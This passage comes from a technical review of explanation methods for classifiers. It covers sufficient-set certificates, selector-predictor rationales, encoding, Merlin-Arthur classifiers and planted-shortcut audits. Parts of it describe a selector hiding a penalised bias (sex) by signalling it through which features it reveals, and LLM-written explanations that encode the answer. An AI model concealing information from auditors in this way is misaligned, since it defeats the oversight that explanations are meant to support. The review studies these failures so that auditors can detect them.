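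One of their case studies shows that such certificates can leave out the obvious evidence. A classifier decides whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses, and on the board in question X has filled the top row. Once the constraints include the rule that players take turns, one certificate consists of three empty squares and a square containing an O, with none of the X's. It is still valid because X has won every legal finished game with those four squares.

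Cooper and Amgoud regard some of these certificates as superfluous. They discard a sufficient set if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. Suppose every opacity comes with a tag but some tags appear without an opacity. For the model that uses only tags, {T} covers more patients than {O}, and the method correctly discards {O}. But if the two always occur together, both sets cover the same patients, and the method doesn't discard {O}. Gorji and Rubin treat such sets as equivalent and keep an arbitrary one, so they might present {O} as the explanation and never mention the tag.

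This is reasonable if the constraint holds everywhere. Two of Gorji and Rubin's examples are that a pregnant patient is a woman and that a month can't be both May and June. A link between tags and opacities doesn't hold everywhere, because it is an accident of one hospital's habits and will break when the model moves to another. An auditor should therefore impose only constraints that will hold wherever people use the model. Cooper and Amgoud also consider checking sets against a sample, such as a dataset, which greatly reduces the computation. But every accidental link in the sample then acts as a constraint, including those that create shortcuts.

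Unrealistic fill-ins avoid the problem by separating the tag from the opacity, but they may make the model behave oddly. Camburu and colleagues give an example with an invented model that rates the taste of a beer by finding the sentiment word closest to "tastes". The review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Masking the first "amazing" and the word "smell" makes the model attach the second "amazing" to "tastes". The masking therefore creates a certificate, consisting of "tastes" and the second "amazing", that preserves the rating even though the model doesn't use the second "amazing" to rate the full review.

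A compromise is to break only the suspected link and keep everything else realistic. Kelly and Chockler allow the masked part of an image to be filled from another image instead of left blank, which is equivalent to pasting the candidate evidence onto a different picture. For the model that uses only tags, an auditor could paste an opacity from a tagged patient into an untagged X-ray. The model would answer "healthy", which proves that {O} is not sufficient. The auditor must already suspect the tag to run this test, and in a real image the edges of the pasted area could affect the answer.

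### Artifacts that cover the whole image

A tag is in one place, so a certificate can identify it. Blur, contrast and scanner noise affect the whole image, and each part may provide only weak evidence.

Suppose a scanner leaves a faint trace in all 49 patches of an X-ray, and a model predicts pneumonia if it detects the trace in at least 25 of them. Under the strictest rule, any 25 patches form a certificate and no 24 patches are enough. There are about 63 trillion such certificates, each covering just over half the image. Removing any 24 patches leaves the prediction unchanged, so no single patch is necessary. A search would return an arbitrary certificate, and nothing in it would suggest that the scanner was responsible.

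If the trace is strong enough for the model to recognise it in a single patch, the certificates are small but no more informative. In the study by Zech and colleagues, for example, an average of 35.7 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

Part of the difficulty is that pixels are the wrong features for describing blur. Cooper and Amgoud construct a similar case in which a classifier uses a single feature, but the constraints make that feature true exactly when about half of the others are. The certificates then include the feature the classifier uses and every sufficiently large combination of the others. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage method discards the combinations and keeps the single feature.

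The same approach could work for scanners if the features included the scanner model or the level of blur, and the certificate might then be a single feature. But an image classifier receives only pixels, so an auditor would have to think of the property in advance and find a way to vary it, for example by blurring sharp images and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

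A certificate can omit a shortcut that was also sufficient, so some researchers require more than sufficiency. For Kelly and Chockler, a set is complete only if the image keeps its label when everything else is masked and loses it when the set is masked. They credit Bharti, Yi and Sulam with earlier definitions of sufficiency and necessity, from 2025, and describe their own contribution as definitions based on a theory of causation and a way to compute them.

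For the patient with all three features, {T} is not complete, because the model still answers "pneumonia" from the two medical signs when the tag is masked. {O, C} is not complete either, because the model gives the same answer from the tag when both signs are masked. The minimal complete sets are {T, O} and {T, C}, so every complete set includes the tag.

This follows from Kelly and Chockler's proof that in a monotonic model, every sufficient set overlaps with every set whose removal changes the label. If an artifact is sufficient by itself in such a model, every complete set must therefore include at least part of it. But image classifiers are not monotonic, as the ladybug image briefly classified as a newt shows, so complete sets cannot be relied on to expose such shortcuts. Masking the medical signs might change the label even though the tag is still visible, and a complete set could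 then omit the tag.

Finding an exact complete set is again co-NP-complete, so Kelly and Chockler use an approximate method. It ranks the pixels by how much they seem to contribute to the label, then copies them in that order onto a blank image while masking them in the original. It stops when the model gives the new image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked image. If the user wants the confidence to match the original exactly, the method then adds what they call adjustment pixels. The whole process takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50.

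The label the model gives the unmasked part of an image can also be informative. When the researchers masked the complete set in a photograph of a colobus monkey, which included its muzzle, ResNet50 changed its answer to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The model had apparently used the masked area to identify the species, while the rest was enough to recognise a monkey. If masking a watermark and part of an object produced an unrelated label, the result would be harder to interpret, because the auditor would not know which of the two had mattered.

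Complete sets also tend to be large. Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while complete sets that matched the original confidence averaged about 53%. A set covering half of an X-ray might well include a tag without anyone noticing. Even in the small example, {T, O} makes the tag look like a supporting detail next to a genuine sign of disease. {T, O} is also a certificate for the stricter model with a threshold of 3, which never diagnoses pneumonia from a tag alone. To find out whether a model does, the auditor still has to test it on an X-ray of a healthy patient with a tag.

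## Models trained to select their own evidence

The methods so far look for sufficient features in an already trained model. Another approach builds the selection into the model, using two networks. A *selector* reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a *predictor* predicts the label from those features alone. Developers train the two together, rewarding accurate predictions and short selections. Lei and colleagues proposed this design for text in 2016. Researchers often call the selected words a *rationale*.

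The selection is a sufficient set by design, since the predictor receives nothing else. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) mention a related advantage, a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole model, because the selector also processes those words and they may have influenced its choice. The selection may also contain more than a certificate, since the predictor may not use all of its input.

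### What the training objective rewards

Write X for the input, Y for its label, M for a mask of ones and zeros, and Z for the selection, which keeps the features where M is 1. The usual goal is to maximize

I(Y; Z) − λ|M|,

where |M| is the number of selected features and λ is the price of each one. The mutual information I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty left after seeing the selection. Researchers can't calculate it exactly for real text, so they train the predictor to minimize its cross-entropy loss, whose lowest possible value is H(Y | Z).

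This objective does not require the selected features to be relevant to the task, and its penalty on each feature favours compact artifacts. Suppose half of a set of beer reviews are positive. Four words in different parts of each review give the true reason for the label and predict it with 90% accuracy. A stray comma predicts it with 89% accuracy but adds no information once the four words are known. The words provide 0.531 bits of information about the label, and the comma provides 0.500. With a penalty of 0.02 bits per feature, the words score 0.451 and the comma 0.480, so the objective favours the comma although it is slightly less predictive. Many versions also penalize each switch between selected and unselected text, so that the selection reads as a phrase. Selecting the four isolated words takes eight switches, compared with two for the comma.

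A model can select a spurious feature even when it is no shorter than the genuine evidence. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2020) gives an example in which a model must justify a positive score for a beer's smell. The review contains a remark about the smell, a remark about the palate and an overall verdict. The paper sets the probabilities so that each of the three predicts the score with exactly 90% accuracy, so the objective doesn't favor the remark about smell.

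### Correlated ratings in beer reviews

Chang and colleagues tested this on real beer reviews that rate appearance, aroma and palate separately. Good beers tend to score well on all three, and they trained the model on 10,000 reviews in which the ratings were especially closely correlated. They then compared the words the model selected with sentences that annotators had matched to each aspect, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model selected.

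When the standard model selected 20 words, its F1 scores were 12.3 for appearance, 34.3 for aroma and 21.6 for palate. Only 13.5% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, yet it predicted the appearance label with 77.7% accuracy. A remark about taste is the wrong evidence for a judgment about appearance, though it is not strictly an artifact, since good beers tend to both look and taste good.

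Invariant rationalization, the remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, needs training data divided into *environments*, such as different brands of beer. The true cause should predict the label equally well in each environment, while other cues should not. In their example, 50% of remarks about smell are positive in one environment and 60% in another. The chance of a positive score after a positive remark about smell is 90% in both, but the chance after a positive overall verdict rises from 90% to 92.6%. The researchers train two predictors on the same selection and give only one of them the environment as an input. If that input improves prediction, the selection is not invariant, and training penalizes the selector.

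With this penalty, the F1 scores rose to 53.5, 42.6 and 48.0. Accuracy would have been a poor measure of this improvement, because a competing method predicted appearance slightly more accurately than invariant rationalization (82.6% against 81.3%), but its F1 score was 14.5.

Chang and colleagues also planted punctuation in movie reviews. It matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% in the two halves of the test set. The standard model selected the punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. Invariant rationalization never selected it and was 87.1% accurate.

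Invariant rationalization can expose only cues whose link to the label changes between environments. It would miss a chest drain that predicts a pneumothorax equally well at every hospital. The method can also fail on ordinary reviews. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) shows a beer review for which the standard model selected the same words for aroma and palate, and invariant rationalization selected the wrong words for palate and taste.

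### Scoring what is left after removal

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object that penalties are hard to balance. If the penalty is too weak, artifacts still beat meaningless words. If it is too strong, it drowns out the signal that separates the true cause from noise. They abandon mutual information and look at the text that remains after removing the selection, X₋Z. Their selector maximizes

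D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The selector also has to keep to a target length.

In their example, a beer's brand influences both its appearance and its taste, and the remark about appearance determines the appearance label with 90% probability. A positive remark about taste alone gives a 75.6% chance of a positive label, so mutual information would reward selecting it. If both remarks are positive, removing the one about taste leaves the probability at 90%, while removing the one about appearance lowers it to 75.6%. The divergence between the predictions before and after removal is therefore zero for the taste remark and about 0.1 bits for the appearance remark. Removing meaningless words also gives zero, so the selector gains nothing by choosing the taste remark over them.

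The table gives F1 scores for selections of about 10% of the text.

| Reviews | Standard objective | Invariant rationalization | Divergence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 | 36.2 | 65.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 | not tested | 54.4 |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 | not tested | 46.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | not tested | 36.6 |

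The new criterion had the best score in 17 of 18 comparisons across three selection lengths, and its largest lead over the next-best method was 10.4 points. Its large gain over the standard objective on aroma is less reliable, because the standard model's scores varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 21.7).

In the 2024 comparison, invariant rationalization did worse than the standard model, although Chang and colleagues had found that it did better. The comparison took its figures for that method from another paper, and Chang and colleagues had deliberately trained on highly correlated reviews, so the ranking of the remedies may depend a good deal on the data.

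The theory behind the new criterion assumes that a spurious feature adds no information once the true cause is known. This holds for taste in the brand example but not for the overall verdict in the example by Chang and colleagues, because the smell score itself influences the verdict. If the remark about smell and the verdict are both positive, the chance of a positive score is 98.8%. Removing either one lowers it to 90%, so the criterion can't distinguish them. The punctuation planted in the movie reviews also adds information beyond the true cause. A ruler beside a mole could too, if it reflects something the dermatologist saw that the photograph doesn't show.

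Like other removal tests, the criterion can also miss the true cause when something else in the text is enough to predict the label.

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) describes a method that tests both the sufficiency and the necessity of each word. It outperformed the other methods on most measures when tested on beer reviews with spurious punctuation added, though it had more trouble avoiding the punctuation for aroma than for palate. Liu and colleagues consider it practical only for very short texts, because testing each word separately takes so much computation.

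### Encoding the answer in the choice of features

These remedies address correlations already in the data, but a selector can also create one. Suppose a model must label X-rays "healthy" or "pneumonia", and the top corners of every X-ray are black. The selector classifies the whole image, then selects the top left pixel for pneumonia and the top right pixel for healthy lungs. The predictor learns what each position means, so it is as accurate as the selector. The selected pixel is always black, so its value contains no information about the patient. But the masked image also reveals which pixel the selector chose, so I(Y; Z) can reach its maximum of one bit if half the patients have pneumonia.

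This is called *encoding*. It involves mask leakage, but here training rewards it. The black pixel isn't a spurious certificate, because black corners don't predict pneumonia in the dataset. The real reason for the answer may still be an artifact. If the selector recognised pneumonia from a hospital tag, the explanation would show a black corner but not the tag.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that encoding can be the best solution to the training objective. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, an optimal selector never needs to select more than one feature. The selector can also convey uncertainty by using different selections for different probabilities.

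To detect encoding, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs from which they have removed each feature at random with probability one half. The positions of the remaining features then contain no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from their values. Retraining a network on the selections would allow mask leakage. Their selector-predictor model, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. They compare REAL-X on handwritten digits with two existing methods, L2X and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a control version whose two networks train together.

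| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. EVAL-X's training would almost never have included images with so few pixels visible, so its 11.4% accuracy may not be exact, but it is implausible that one pixel's value could identify a digit 96% of the time. On X-rays with normal or enlarged hearts, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance.

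Jethani and colleagues also describe how a selector can omit a feature that matters only because it determines which other features to use. A blood test for heart damage, for example, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the blood test to choose the scan, then leave the test out of its selection. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the other methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time, but REAL-X also made more irrelevant selections. A hospital tag could act like the blood test and never appear in an explanation.

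EVAL-X does not detect ordinary artifacts, because it learns how well the selected values predict the label in the dataset. If a tag predicts pneumonia in that dataset, it gets a high score.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition based on conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it contains helps to predict the label even when their values are already known. In the X-ray example, knowing that the visible pixel is black doesn't help, but knowing that it is the top left one is enough to predict the label. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations written by a large language model encoded the answer in the task they tested.

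A selection that predicts the label better than the whole input does is a warning sign. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that this can happen when an explanation method has access to the true label. If the label is a coin toss and the method reveals one feature for heads and another for tails, the selection predicts every toss, even though the full input does no better than chance.

### Meaningless patterns in clean data

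A partial form of encoding can begin by chance. According to Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper, a selector may happen to pick full stops more often from positive reviews than from negative ones, even though full stops are equally common in both. The predictor then learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking more of them. In an illustrative example from the paper, the selector picks only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance.

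One group of researchers trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It labeled about 95% of the training reviews correctly, whereas a predictor trained on full reviews labeled only about 58% correctly from the same fragments. The researchers concluded that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. However, its accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so it may have memorized the training fragments. The second predictor may also have done poorly partly because it had never seen fragments.

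Their other test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select words from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, and it succeeded very often against the standard model. Some of those successes could be legitimate, because a negative review may contain real praise. To fix the model, they trained the predictor to favor neither label when given the words the attacker chose. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, and F1 scores on beer reviews improved in all nine comparisons with the standard model, by up to 9 points. On hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy slipped from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy again did not reflect the quality of the selections.

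### Sensible words that the predictor ignores

The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose the model selects "pours a clear golden colour." but its predictor uses only the full stop. The selection is sufficient, but the certificate within it is just the full stop. A person would have marked the same words, so the F1 score is high and the explanation looks right.

The planted punctuation shows that a model doesn't necessarily rely on all the evidence it selects. A predictor that relied on punctuation alone would have been right on about 20% of the test reviews. The standard model was right on 72.3%, so it must have relied mostly on other words, even though its selections usually included the punctuation. The selections therefore made this model look worse than it was, but they would make a predictor that used only the full stop look better than it was.

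To check whether a model uses all the text it selects, an auditor can search the selection for a smaller sufficient set or edit the selection's wording. If the model still answers "positive" after the auditor changes "clear golden" to "murky brown", it was not using the description of the colour.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversary to prevent encoding. The classifiers are named after a protocol in complexity theory. Arthur is the predictor, and two selectors choose the features he sees. Merlin tries to lead him to the correct class, and Morgana tries to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the features and may answer "Don't know".

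If every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky, Merlin could show Arthur the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. But Morgana could then show Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to stop accepting sea and sky as evidence, and Merlin has to show something found in only one class, such as the boat.

*Completeness* is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. *Soundness* is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. Both are taken for whichever class has the worse result, and an auditor can measure them on test data. Together they give a lower limit on the *precision* of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. In the boat example, the sea has a precision of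 only 50% if the classes are equally common. If Arthur's error rates are ε_c with Merlin and ε_s with Morgana, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the size of the larger class relative to the smaller. α compares Morgana's success at exploiting Merlin's features with Merlin's own success, so the guarantee is weak if Morgana is much worse at searching than Merlin. κ is the *asymmetric feature correlation*, which is large when a group of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

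Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with fish and fruit. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50% and it cannot be used to tell the classes apart. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right in six of the seven pictures in each class. Morgana can fool Arthur only in the two pictures that show six objects. Both error rates are therefore as low as 1/7.

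In this dataset κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of only about 36%, which is consistent with the true value of 50%. Anyone who ignored the correlation and set κ to 1 would wrongly conclude that the precision was at least 71%. The effect is just as strong at lower error rates. With both error rates at 5% and the other quantities equal to 1, the guaranteed precision is 90% for κ = 1, 71% for κ = 6 and 44% for κ = 20.

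Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the largest number of possible features in one input, which is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small in practice and suspect that Merlin would have trouble finding the features that make it large. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the lower bound calculated on that assumption, although the bound was very loose for the smallest selections.

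They also tried to make Merlin hide a bias. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one of 12 features, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide sex, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

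The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because Merlin could otherwise use them to signal sex. This points to the guarantee's main limit for finding shortcuts, which is that precision measures how well a feature predicts the class in the dataset, whether or not the feature is relevant. If only horse photographs carry a source tag, the tag has a precision of 100%, and Morgana can't find it in any other photograph. Merlin can therefore show the tag without lowering soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that Morgana prevents spurious correlations in the masks but not those in the original data.

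### Networks trained for concise sufficient sets

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues, trains a single network to produce both a label and a sufficient set. Unlike the predictor in the designs above, this network sees the whole input when it chooses the label. It then processes a second version of the input in which only the selected features keep their values. The training loss is

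L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a different answer on the masked input, and the third penalises large sets. The fill-in rule can be a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging small changes an attack can find.

The network produces its explanation for an image in a fraction of a millisecond, while a search can take minutes. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet, about 2 points on CIFAR-10, and less than one point on movie reviews and SNLI.

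Set size depended heavily on the fill-in rule. For handwritten digits, the sets averaged 23.7% of the image with a black baseline, 1.4% with small changes and 0.65% with random values. The 1.4% figure can mislead because small changes leave the pixels outside the set close to their original values, so the network still receives nearly the whole image. If a prediction is stable under small changes, even an empty set would pass the test. The same caution applies to the ImageNet sets, which covered only 0.46% of the image and passed 81% of the time.

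The sets were much larger for text, covering 50% of a movie review and 54% of an SNLI example when the replacement words were random. A weak penalty on size may be part of the reason. In an experiment on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that sets stayed near 50% when this penalty was very weak, apparently because the network kept its arbitrary initial selection. When a set covers half of an SNLI example, a telltale "not" can easily go unnoticed among sensible words.

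Bassan and colleagues measured the sets' size, speed and how often the sets preserved the prediction. These measures would not reveal a dataset artifact or encoding. Encoding is possible because the same network learns both to select features and to classify the masked input. The digit sets found with random values average about five pixels and preserve the label 99% of the time. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit by their values, so the network may be using their positions. An evaluator trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, could test this.

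## Tests with planted shortcuts and human judges

Most of the models described so far learned their shortcuts by accident, so nobody could be sure what a correct explanation of them would show. Experimenters can know this when they plant the shortcut themselves. They add an artifact to one class's training data, insert it into clean inputs to confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether explanations point to it. Most of these experiments tested feature attributions rather than certificates, but inserting the artifact into clean inputs is itself a test of sufficiency.

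### Confirming that a model relies on the artifact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag, and the engineer has no idea. To recreate this situation, they trained models on altered images and measured each model's *spurious score*. If c is the artifact, j is the class that carried it in training, and x + c is the image x with the artifact added, the score is

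P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

They took clean images that the model did not assign to class j, added the artifact, and scored the model by the fraction of answers that changed to j. They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and every artifact they used. A score of 0.85 means the artifact was sufficient for its class in 85% of these images, with real images as the background. The scale-bar experiment on moles measured much the same thing.

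Experimenters who plant a shortcut can easily be wrong about what the model uses if they don't check. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always appeared against different backgrounds. Its designers had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. But a model trained on those images was also highly accurate when it saw only the animals, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right.

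Zhou and colleagues corrupt the original labels so that a model needs the artifact to achieve high accuracy. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the artifact according to the new labels. A model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so a model that clearly beats this limit must be using it. At r = 0.5, the new labels are random, and the original photograph doesn't help predict them. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy without the artifact is then practically zero.

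The two designs produce different kinds of reliance. At r = 0.5, a nearly perfect model must answer "positive" when the artifact is present and "negative" when it is absent, almost regardless of the rest of the photograph. The artifact is then both necessary and sufficient for a "positive" answer. A high spurious score shows only that the artifact is sufficient, since the model may also be able to recognise the class from genuine features.

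Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use an artifact's absence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The model may answer "negative" because the top edge is blank, and a heatmap that highlights the blank edge is then correct. They therefore count attribution to any place where an artifact could have appeared.

### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

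Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three artifacts: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked the stage before puberty.

They tested four attribution methods based on gradients. To compare heatmaps, they used a standard index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Three measures cover different situations:

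- The *known spurious signal detection measure* compares a shortcut model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the artifact. High values are good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the heatmaps of a shortcut model and a normal model on clean images. It represents an auditor who doesn't know about the artifact and has no images that contain it. High values are bad, because the shortcut model's heatmaps then give no warning.
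- The *false alarm measure* compares the two models' heatmaps on images with the artifact. High values are bad here too, because the normal model then looks as if it used the artifact. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Artifact and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
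| Tag: shortcut model and ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: both models, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: both models, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: shortcut model and ideal heatmap | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both models, clean images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
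| Blur: both models, blurred images | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A heatmap that highlights the tag is poor evidence that a model relies on it. The heatmaps of shortcut models marked the tag, so an auditor who already suspected it could have used them to confirm the suspicion. But the heatmaps of normal models marked it too, even though adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' answers. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient heatmaps of normal models were more similar to the ideal heatmap (0.76) than those of shortcut models (0.71). Inserting the tag into clean images separates the two kinds of model by definition, but only someone who suspects the tag can run that test.

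The blur result is less secure than it looks in the table. Another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison between shortcut models and the ideal heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusion on the lower figures. The two tables roughly agree for the tag.

Their cause-for-concern figures are also hard to interpret. Except for guided backpropagation, the values on clean images were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps of the two kinds of model did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much, and an auditor with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

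Zhou and colleagues found similar weaknesses with artifacts that have no sharp outline. They assigned random labels to images of similar bird species, marked the positive class with a watermark, noise, blur, or a change in brightness or hue, and trained 100 networks to predict the labels. For the about 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they calculated the share of total attribution that fell inside the altered region, which they expected to be close to 100%. None of the five attribution methods came consistently close. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have scored 40%.

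The expectation of 100% may be slightly too strict. A network might recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case pixels outside the patch would influence the answer even though they carry no information about the label. But this seems unlikely to account for nearly a third of the attribution. The earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

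### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues tried two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did poorly on blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones. An automatic method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

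Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects a given prediction. For a test image with the tag, a shortcut model's most influential training images tended to have the tag too, which an auditor might notice. But a common quality check for these rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the test image's own class, and shortcut models scored better on it than normal ones, so an auditor who relied on it would have trusted the wrong model.

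Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's parameters, then calculate which pixels of the training image affect that score. They report that the resulting heatmaps reveal shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attributions miss.

All these tests assume an honest developer, but explanations can also be manipulated on purpose.

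### Would people recommend the model?

To find out whether explanations help people, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants, but not the others (the "blinded" participants), that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

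| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, blinded | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to reject the shortcut models conclusively, and that among unblinded participants, only the TCAV group rejected them. That is accurate, since blinded participants gave shortcut models a median of 3, the middle of the scale, with every type of explanation. But the conclusion leaves out that these medians were lower than the 4 they gave when they saw only predictions, and the researchers marked all three results as statistically significant.

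People may give a model a lower rating without having noticed a problem with it. The group that saw influential images also gave normal models a 3, so those images seem to have made people more sceptical in general. The SmoothGrad and TCAV groups gave normal models a median of 4 and shortcut models a 3, but participants who knew about possible spurious signals and saw only predictions preferred the shortcut model, 4 to 3. A one-point difference between medians is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The ratings are also not enough to tell whether anyone identified the artifact.

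### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), that the similarity measures barely distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. They invented an ideal heatmap method, which always marks what the model uses, and another that produces pure noise. On simple images of hearts and ovals, the ideal method scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals, and the noise scored 0.965.

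Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind had produced each explanation, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, and guessing gives 50%.

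The name comes from information theory. If both kinds of model are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their trained classifiers usually fell short of this ideal loss.

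They used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

| Collection and artifact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
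| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Noise left traces in the explanations even though it has no location to highlight. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate for heatmaps of images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the artifact's class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

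The paper's subtitle suggests that explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, but the artifact was unknown only in a limited sense. The classifier was trained on 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into shortcut and clean ones, and it was tested on the same artifact. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection. The classifier also doesn't identify the artifact, and it may have detected some general side effect of training on altered images. The results suggest that the heatmaps contain more information than people can use, which is consistent with the finding that people miss shortcuts.

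### Planted words in text

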